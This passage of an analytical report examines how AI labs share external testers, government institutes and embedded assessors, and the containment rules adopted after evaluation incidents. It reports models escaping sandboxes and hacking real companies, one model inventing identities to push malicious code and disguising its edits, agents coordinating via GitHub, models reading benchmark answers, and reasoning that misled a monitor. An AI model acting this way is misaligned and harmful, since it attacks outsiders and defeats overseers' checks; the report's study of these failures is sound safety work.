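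Constantin argues that this makes the episode evidence about how labs manage a supplier, whereas four independent escapes would have been evidence about what the models can do. The argument usefully corrects the impression that four labs had separately lost control of their models. But it goes too far in treating the models as simply doing what the exercise asked, as Anthropic had also come close to doing in July, because Opus 4.7 carried on against a company it had identified as real.

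### What Anthropic now requires of testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It has resumed them under a set of practices that it asks of every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards, and that it also follows itself. Anthropic sets out four parts:

- **Isolation.** The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.
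- **Checks before the test.** The tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The tester also confirms that the task has a solution.
- **Explicit limits.** Every prompt states which targets and actions the exercise allows. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
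- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Most of these respond directly to what went wrong. Verifying isolation would have exposed the open connection. Phrasing the limits as instructions avoids giving the model a false statement that it can use to explain away signs that it is on the real internet. Checking that a task has a solution also makes sense, because in two of the first three incidents Claude turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. OpenAI's agents behaved similarly with ExploitGym tasks that looked impossible.

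Anthropic's experiments suggest that the written limits may be the weakest of the four. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when it was reminded of the permitted targets immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A limit stated only at the start of a run lasting a day or more could therefore lose much of its effect. But it might be better than a late reminder at keeping the model from heading toward a harmful step in the first place, which the replays didn't test.

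Monitoring has to make up for this. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. The Mythos 5 case showed that a monitor that depends on the model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning, so it is safer to rely on records of what the model did and where it connected.

The published practices may also have a gap, since they do not include a way for a model to abort its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to do so.

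The requirements cover only tests of Anthropic's models. But a contractor that rebuilds its environment for one large customer may well use the same version for the others, so OpenAI, Meta and Google could benefit from Anthropic's demands without making their own. OpenAI has said it is reviewing its own rules for outside testing, including isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test.

### A shared weakness and a shared warning

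Outside testers offer more varied tests than a lab could build alone. But when four labs use the same tester, they also share its weaknesses. The open connection was a common-cause failure, because competitors with separate staff, models and security teams all depended on one company's network settings.

Each lab might not have been safer on its own, as OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face shows. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it also found misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none led to a break-in to an outside system. Separate environments would have kept Irregular's mistake from reaching four labs, but each lab would have had to find its own mistakes.

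When customers share a test environment, any of them can also find a flaw, and a fix for one can protect them all. The labs benefited little from this for months. Each could have checked the connection but may have assumed that Irregular had. To benefit from sharing a tester, labs would have to agree on who inspects the environment and make sure the others hear about any problem.

Once someone looked for the problem, word spread quickly. On July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done the same thing. It told Google around the same time, more than two months after the Gemini break-ins. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion had led, in just over a week, to the discovery of a second problem involving its own models.

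METR (2026) also checked its own tests, and reported on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This suggests that the problem was not present in every tester's environment.

Sharing a contractor exposed all four labs to the same fault, but it also helped to spread the warning. Irregular held records for all four, so a report from one customer could lead it to the others' break-ins. If the labs had used four contractors, each would have had to find its own incidents. But Irregular could help only after Anthropic had found the problem, and Anthropic searched because OpenAI had publicly disclosed a different kind of failure at a different company. A warning shared only with Irregular's customers would not have prompted that search, because OpenAI's first incident did not involve Irregular.

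According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt its incidents did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. By then Irregular had fixed the fault and the other three labs had described it, so the delay probably did little damage. If OpenAI had taken the same view in July, the break-ins at Irregular might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

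The drawbacks of disclosure explain some of this reluctance. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and Irregular wants labs and testers to agree in advance on how to share such records. But telling other labs that models in a supposedly offline test had reached the internet would have been enough to prompt a useful search.

If Anthropic had caught the January break-in when it happened and told Irregular, the two companies could have closed the connection before the incidents of April and May. An agreement to exchange warnings would not have been enough, because nobody at either company knew about the break-in until August.

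## Government institutes as testers for many labs

Irregular works for the labs whose models it tests. Two government bodies, Britain's AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, also test models from several competing labs. They don't need the labs' business, and they can draw on secret knowledge about real attacks. But AISI had a serious incident of its own in July 2026, during a test in which it had deliberately given the models internet access.

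### What the labs have agreed to

Both institutes get access to models through agreements with the labs. CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST, the agreements cover tests before a model's release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Labs often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

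AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did. It had been testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since at least 2024. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* describes AISI's access as voluntary too. Labs trust the institute enough to let it switch off their classifiers. It tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, tries to defeat the labs' safeguards, and looks for misbehaviour such as sabotage.

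The labs learn more about the results than the public does. CAISI expects its findings to lead companies to improve their products voluntarily, but NIST's announcement gave only the number of evaluations, not their results. AISI has become more open. When Raconteur published *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI had released two detailed evaluations and had reported on 22 other models without naming them. In 2026, AISI published results for named models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes within weeks of testing them.

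The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access to them. Late that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI's blog lists no joint test of an American model since then. In July 2026 the institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. Kimi K3's weights are public, so governments can test it without Moonshot's permission.

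### The White House review before release

The US government has since added a second route. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that invites labs to submit their most capable models for review. Under the order, security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A lab can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, which the lab and the government choose together.

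Thirty days would be a long time for outside testing, since Irregular usually gets two or three days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 over worries that the order could make American companies less competitive, and the final version cut the review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The order also directs the Treasury and the security agencies to set up a clearinghouse that checks newly found software flaws and coordinates the patches. Participation is voluntary for AI companies. Dangerous-capability tests turn up such flaws, as OpenAI's test of Astra did, so it would help if all labs could report them to the same place.

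People outside the government and the companies involved know little about how the review works. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised the framework, but Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished five weeks later. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between them.

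The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but that doesn't explain why it also keeps the rules for access secret. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework, because the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller developer can't prepare for a review without knowing what it involves.

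The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so labs can decline to take part. Congress would probably have to pass a law to require labs to submit models for testing.

### One test for several labs' models

When each lab tests its own model, a difference in scores may come from the tests rather than the models. AISI can give every model the same test. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared models from several generations on one set of hacking tasks, such as figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code.

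AISI defined each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then ran the models with simple scaffolding and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI used each model's success rates across the set to calculate the model's "time horizon", the length of task it could complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

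Putting all the models on one scale let AISI measure the speed of progress. In February it estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its estimate three months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then came close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

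AISI also ran both models on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising long attacks. On the 32-step corporate attack that AISI had used in April, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

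The token limit and simple scaffolding make these scores comparable but less useful for judging danger because, as AISI acknowledges, they understate what the models can do. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A lab that wants to know the most its model can do still needs to do its own elicitation.

Scores also go out of date quickly. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack twice as often as the version AISI tested in April. If the newer version really is better, a lab couldn't rely on a score from just a few weeks earlier, even for a model with the same name.

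Comparisons between labs are still useful to governments. AISI used its cyber tests to estimate that the best open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have before anyone can download an ability that a few companies now control.

Government testers can also use information that companies lack. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed testers are uniquely able to build knowledge about national security into their tests. The advantage is probably greatest for nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified, but it also applies to hacking. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, when building its newer ranges.

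The hardest of these ranges, called Zero Energy, has stronger defences than the earlier corporate network, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of these took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was defending the network.

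Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A lab's own test would be less likely to prompt official advice so quickly. But Zero Energy can't yet be used to compare labs, because AISI has published results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test others later.

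### The international network's joint exercise

Institutes can also pool their tests with one another. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise on AI agents run by AISI and eight other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity.

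The tests of fraud and leaks used 158 tasks, half on each subject. Most came from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Korean. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful, and it passed if it refused. Others gave it a harmless job that involved reading a file containing a malicious instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass these, the agent had to ignore the instruction. Two models acted as agents, two more judged the results, and people checked the judgments.

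Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, and the other participants analysed the results in their languages. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. This arrangement is good for comparing languages and for comparing AI judges with human ones. It provides little evidence of how much two institutes' scores would differ if each tested the same model separately, which a lab would need to know before accepting one institute's result in place of another's. Seah and colleagues also analysed the effects of different prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines used for the cyber tests, either of which could cause two testers to get different scores for the same model.

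The participants cared more about improving their methods than about the scores, and they did not name the models. Nobody could therefore use the results to warn others about a particular model, but the exercise also created little risk. In the tests of fraud and leaks, the tools were fake, so an agent that tried to send money or read somebody's messages only set off a simulation. Seah and colleagues accepted some loss of realism to avoid unintended real-world effects.

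### AISI's incident with Mythos 5

AISI made the opposite choice in July 2026, when it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It switched off the labs' classifiers and allowed full internet access, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

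In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping they or their AI tools would run them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

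AISI had given the models the internet connection, so they didn't have to break out of anything. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents what they must not do online. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

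The GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Irregular reported failures in fewer than one in 10,000 of its own advanced simulations. The two tests were too different to compare fairly, but the gap suggests that a deliberate decision about internet access can matter far more than the number of tests.

AISI noticed the problem on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But agents had been misbehaving since July 25, and AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself.

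It is hard to believe that AISI's incident was a stunt to advertise a powerful model, as commentators mentioned by the law firm Pinsent Masons suspected of incidents of this kind. AISI has no model to sell, and GitHub, the code-sharing site that the agents used, confirmed that the agents had violated its terms.

Some of the agents also worked together. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Separate sealed copies of a test would have kept OpenAI's agents apart, but they don't help if the agents can all reach the same public website. AISI was running models from competing labs on the same challenge, so nothing in the set-up would have stopped one lab's model from working with another's.

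### Warnings before and after

OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave. This timing bears on the case for exchanging warnings. The disclosure didn't prevent the incident, perhaps because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox and AISI's didn't need to.

A warning from Anthropic would have been more relevant. By July 24, Anthropic had identified break-ins by its own models, including Mythos 5, in tests with an open internet connection. If it had sent an alert that day to every organisation testing its models, AISI could have closed its internet connection before the first unsanctioned action. AISI's account mentions no such alert, and Anthropic did not notify even Irregular until July 27. An agreement to exchange warnings would have helped here only if it covered government testers as well as labs and got warnings out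 within a day.

AISI's disclosure did help others afterwards. AISI turned the attack on the open-source project into a simulated test and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A failure by one lab's model thus became a test for another lab's, which is a clear advantage of a common tester. Anthropic also built simulations from aspects of the AISI and Hugging Face incidents and ran them on a model it had deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. That model was prone to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

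AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) describes three changes it made with the NCSC's help. It tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing. The pause was sensible, but because the labs shared a tester, every lab lost the same outside check for about two months.

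AISI also planned an independent review by METR. So far, the published explanations of Mythos 5's behaviour come mainly from AISI, which examined it again in October. Anthropic left the incident out of its September assessment and said it would analyse those transcripts separately.

### Kimi K3 and the public answer key

AISI also gives away much of its testing software, so other testers can benefit from its work without sending AISI their models. Around the time of AISI's incident, Frontier Security, an American company, was testing Kimi K3 with AISI's benchmark software when the model copied the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers instead of solving the task.

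ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* explains how this was possible. Frontier's sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed a list of approved sites for maintaining software packages, and the model could reach GitHub through that list. The model did not break into anything, and the known damage was to the test result.

Frontier's chief executive said the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped it. That may be true, but The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models AISI had checked for cheating also attempted it.

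The incident shows that sharing software does not by itself make a test safe. Frontier got AISI's tasks, but the safety of the test still depended on Frontier's own network rules. Because the answer key was public, one permissive rule was enough to spoil the result, and any other tester with a similar rule could have had the same problem. AISI could reduce this risk by giving the answers only to testers it has checked and by supplying strict network settings with the tasks.

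### Dependence on governments and labs

Since access is voluntary, a lab could withdraw it or offer less time. The institutes' priorities can also change with the government. CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI also had a new director by May 2026. The executive order then gave the central decision about dangerous hacking ability to the National Security Agency rather than to CAISI. Labs could agree with one another to give governments more time, but competitors agreeing to delay their releases would raise antitrust questions.

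Capacity is another constraint. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. It has taken on a lot of work since then, and the security repairs after its incident occupied several teams at once. An institute like this can run a demanding test on a few important models, but it would struggle to test every version that several labs produce during training.

### Extra tests rather than replacements

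So far, the institutes have tested models in addition to the labs' own testing. OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability with its own tests. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, Astra succeeded every time, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI then tested Astra on Zero Energy. Anthropic resumed both its internal cyber tests and the outside ones. No lab appears to have dropped a dangerous test because an institute runs a similar one.

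Each institute therefore adds a place where powerful models run with reduced safeguards. AISI's agents would not have attacked the open-source project if AISI had not been testing them. In return, governments and the public get a comparison between labs that no lab could credibly make itself, and a check on each model by someone with no interest in selling it. These benefits may well be worth the added risk, particularly now that AISI has tightened its controls, but they do not include fewer dangerous tests.

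Labs would find some tests easier to hand over to an institute than others. During development, they need early and frequent results, which an institute with limited time can't provide. A demanding cyber range that a lab uses only once, shortly before release, would be easier to hand over. If several labs accepted AISI's result on Zero Energy instead of each building an equivalent, there would be fewer such environments to secure and fewer dangerous runs. The labs would first need to know that AISI had fixed the set-up error and given the models enough tokens to show their full ability.

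## Testers who work across several labs

Labs can also pool testers without a government institute. Two rival labs can test each other's models, or one outside team can work at several labs. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and in late 2026 both began letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published the results that August, and OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Both labs relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests, but the models kept their refusal training, so neither lab handled a helpful-only version of the other's models.

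OpenAI tested whether the Claude models put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), made up facts, or schemed against the people they worked for. The Claude models followed the developer's instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They declined to answer up to 70% of the factual questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more wrong.

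Anthropic put OpenAI's models into long simulated situations that gave them chances to misbehave. VentureBeat reported that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and were too willing to help simulated users make drugs, develop biological weapons and plan terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them when it shouldn't have.

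Nearly all of this testing measured behaviour rather than dangerous capability. A model that agrees to help with a biological weapon may still give useless advice. The test closest to measuring capability asked the model to complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded most often, and Anthropic's explanation was that they are better at long tasks in general.

The exchange was fairly safe because each lab kept its own tests and needed only slightly unusual access to models that were already public. Hacking or biology tests would be harder to exchange because a lab would have to give a competitor either sensitive questions and answers or a model with far fewer safeguards.

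Each lab tested for things that the other had less reason to look for. OpenAI's factual questions showed how often Claude refused, and Anthropic's simulations showed how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with misuse. It is less clear how much of this the models' developers already knew. OpenAI knew about the sycophancy, because it had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that April. Anthropic argued that comparing findings is still worthwhile, because one team can't explore all the possible scenarios.

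Neither company appears to have published a second round, although both now have much more dangerous models.

### Assessors inside the labs

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is strong, since most of the agents in that attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

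In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team of six from METR had begun working with this access. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

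Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

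In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models). OpenAI lets them publish independently but can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The details differ, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) show.

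| Assessor and lab | Subject | Access | Publication and confidentiality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can criticise | Сизов |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay | Mowshowitz |
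| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models and training records | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; restrictions on using what employees say | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Nothing on internal-only models; redaction of non-public information | Transluce |
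| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of models' internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | Mowshowitz |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce had found the warning signs in OpenAI's research model before the Hugging Face intrusion, it could not have told the public. It could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives Transluce's full, unredacted findings. A warning could reach people with influence over OpenAI, but it would not reach the other labs.

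The restriction on what Apollo can publish from interviews could also matter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

OpenAI's pilots give testers less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and welcomes the work,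 but points out that the pilots don't meet Altman's promise.

Even an assessor with good access may be unable to show the public much evidence. From August 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information,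 a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for assessors simply to verify a company's claims. Outsiders need to see the evidence so that they can work out what a good safety standard would be. A respected assessor's verdict is useful, but other researchers can't check it without seeing the evidence behind it.

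### Three levels of access

Companies, testers and regulators have lacked a common way to describe how much access a tester gets. In January 2026 *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

- **AL1:** The tester can send the model prompts and read its answers, and gets minimal information about it. This may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
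- **AL2:** The tester also gets a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about the model. This suits a release with a significant jump in ability.
- **AL3:** The tester gets full access to the model's internals, can train it further, and receives comprehensive information. This suits a step-change in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the test.

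The levels are meant to match three meanings of "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires but does not spell out. Testers with a higher level of access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but theft and misuse also become more damaging. A tester who knows how the model's filters work, for example, could help an attacker get round them.

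A tester can have AL1 access to a helpful-only model with its classifiers off, and that access is enough to misuse the model for a cyberattack. The access level alone is therefore a poor guide to how much containment a test needs.

A longer stay at a lab also gives testers time to notice a faulty test and run it again. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while Apollo now has four months at OpenAI.

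GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that assessors inside a lab can get deeper access under stronger security controls. That would be an advantage over sending a model with reduced safeguards to a contractor's test environment. But the current pilots at OpenAI mostly concern alignment and monitoring rather than a model's ability to hack or make biological weapons. Outside tests of dangerous capabilities continue separately. For example, OpenAI had outside teams assess GPT-5's hacking and laboratory planning to supplement its own tests. Embedded assessors have therefore not yet reduced the number of dangerous tests.

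### What an assessor carries from one lab to another

METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both labs. A tester who has seen one lab's monitoring system fail knows what to try at the next lab.

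Testers can also carry commercial secrets between labs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently pass on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that isn't written down. Suppose an assessor learns at Anthropic that an expensive training method doesn't work. If researchers at OpenAI later propose the method, the assessor may steer them away from it without meaning to. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosure, but the assessor would still remember that the method failed.

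This risk is greatest for assessors who study how a lab trains its models. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's work on research speed to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR's staff had seen that information, and METR is also due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Hacking tests can create the same problem, because a technique that brings out a model's full hacking ability may also improve its ordinary software work.

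Labs and assessors can reduce the risk with precautions used in other industries, such as using accounts that expire, limiting each person to the information needed for the job, and keeping the most sensitive documents in an on-site reading room. An assessor can also assign different people to different labs. That is probably the safest option, but it takes more experts and prevents some useful learning. A reasonable compromise would be to separate by lab only the staff who see training methods, and let everyone share what they learn about containment and monitoring failures once the lab has fixed them.

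An organisation trusted by several labs is also an attractive target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. That attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. Assessors who work on a lab's own computers should hold less data that attackers could steal, provided they leave their notes on those computers.

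### Whether labs act on the findings

There is little public evidence that outside assessments change what labs do. The clearest example concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion partly because its tests since the release had shown that the model couldn't do research on its own in key areas.

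METR then updated its review to match changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This suggests Anthropic was willing to correct the report, but doesn't show that METR's criticism changed a decision about the model, which Anthropic had already released.

A later disagreement could provide a better test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. If an assessor's view of a threshold led a lab to add safeguards or delay a model, that would be much stronger evidence than a revised report.

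OpenAI's record is also hard to interpret. METR made recommendations about the experiments in which OpenAI deliberately made gpt-oss more dangerous, and later published an account that included OpenAI's follow-up. After the exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI pointed to GPT-5's improvements on sycophancy, made-up facts and misuse. But GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, so OpenAI must have done most of that work before it had Anthropic's results.

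Outside scrutiny can also help before the assessor reports anything. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, which gave its staff a reason to look at their records again.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the labs, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff.

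Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything, but its work is still useful. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. It takes no payment for these assessments, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. It depends on the labs for access rather than money, and losing access would end this kind of work.

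### A common red-team pool

Labs could go further and set up a common red-team pool, a group of vetted specialists who attack several labs' models to find dangers. Parts of such a pool already exist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. SecureBio works with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

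The best reason for labs to share a pool of testers is that suitable experts are scarce. A biology red team needs people who understand both dangerous pathogens and AI models, and there can't be many of them. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for outside evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Training new testers will take time, and meanwhile the labs are competing for the same people.

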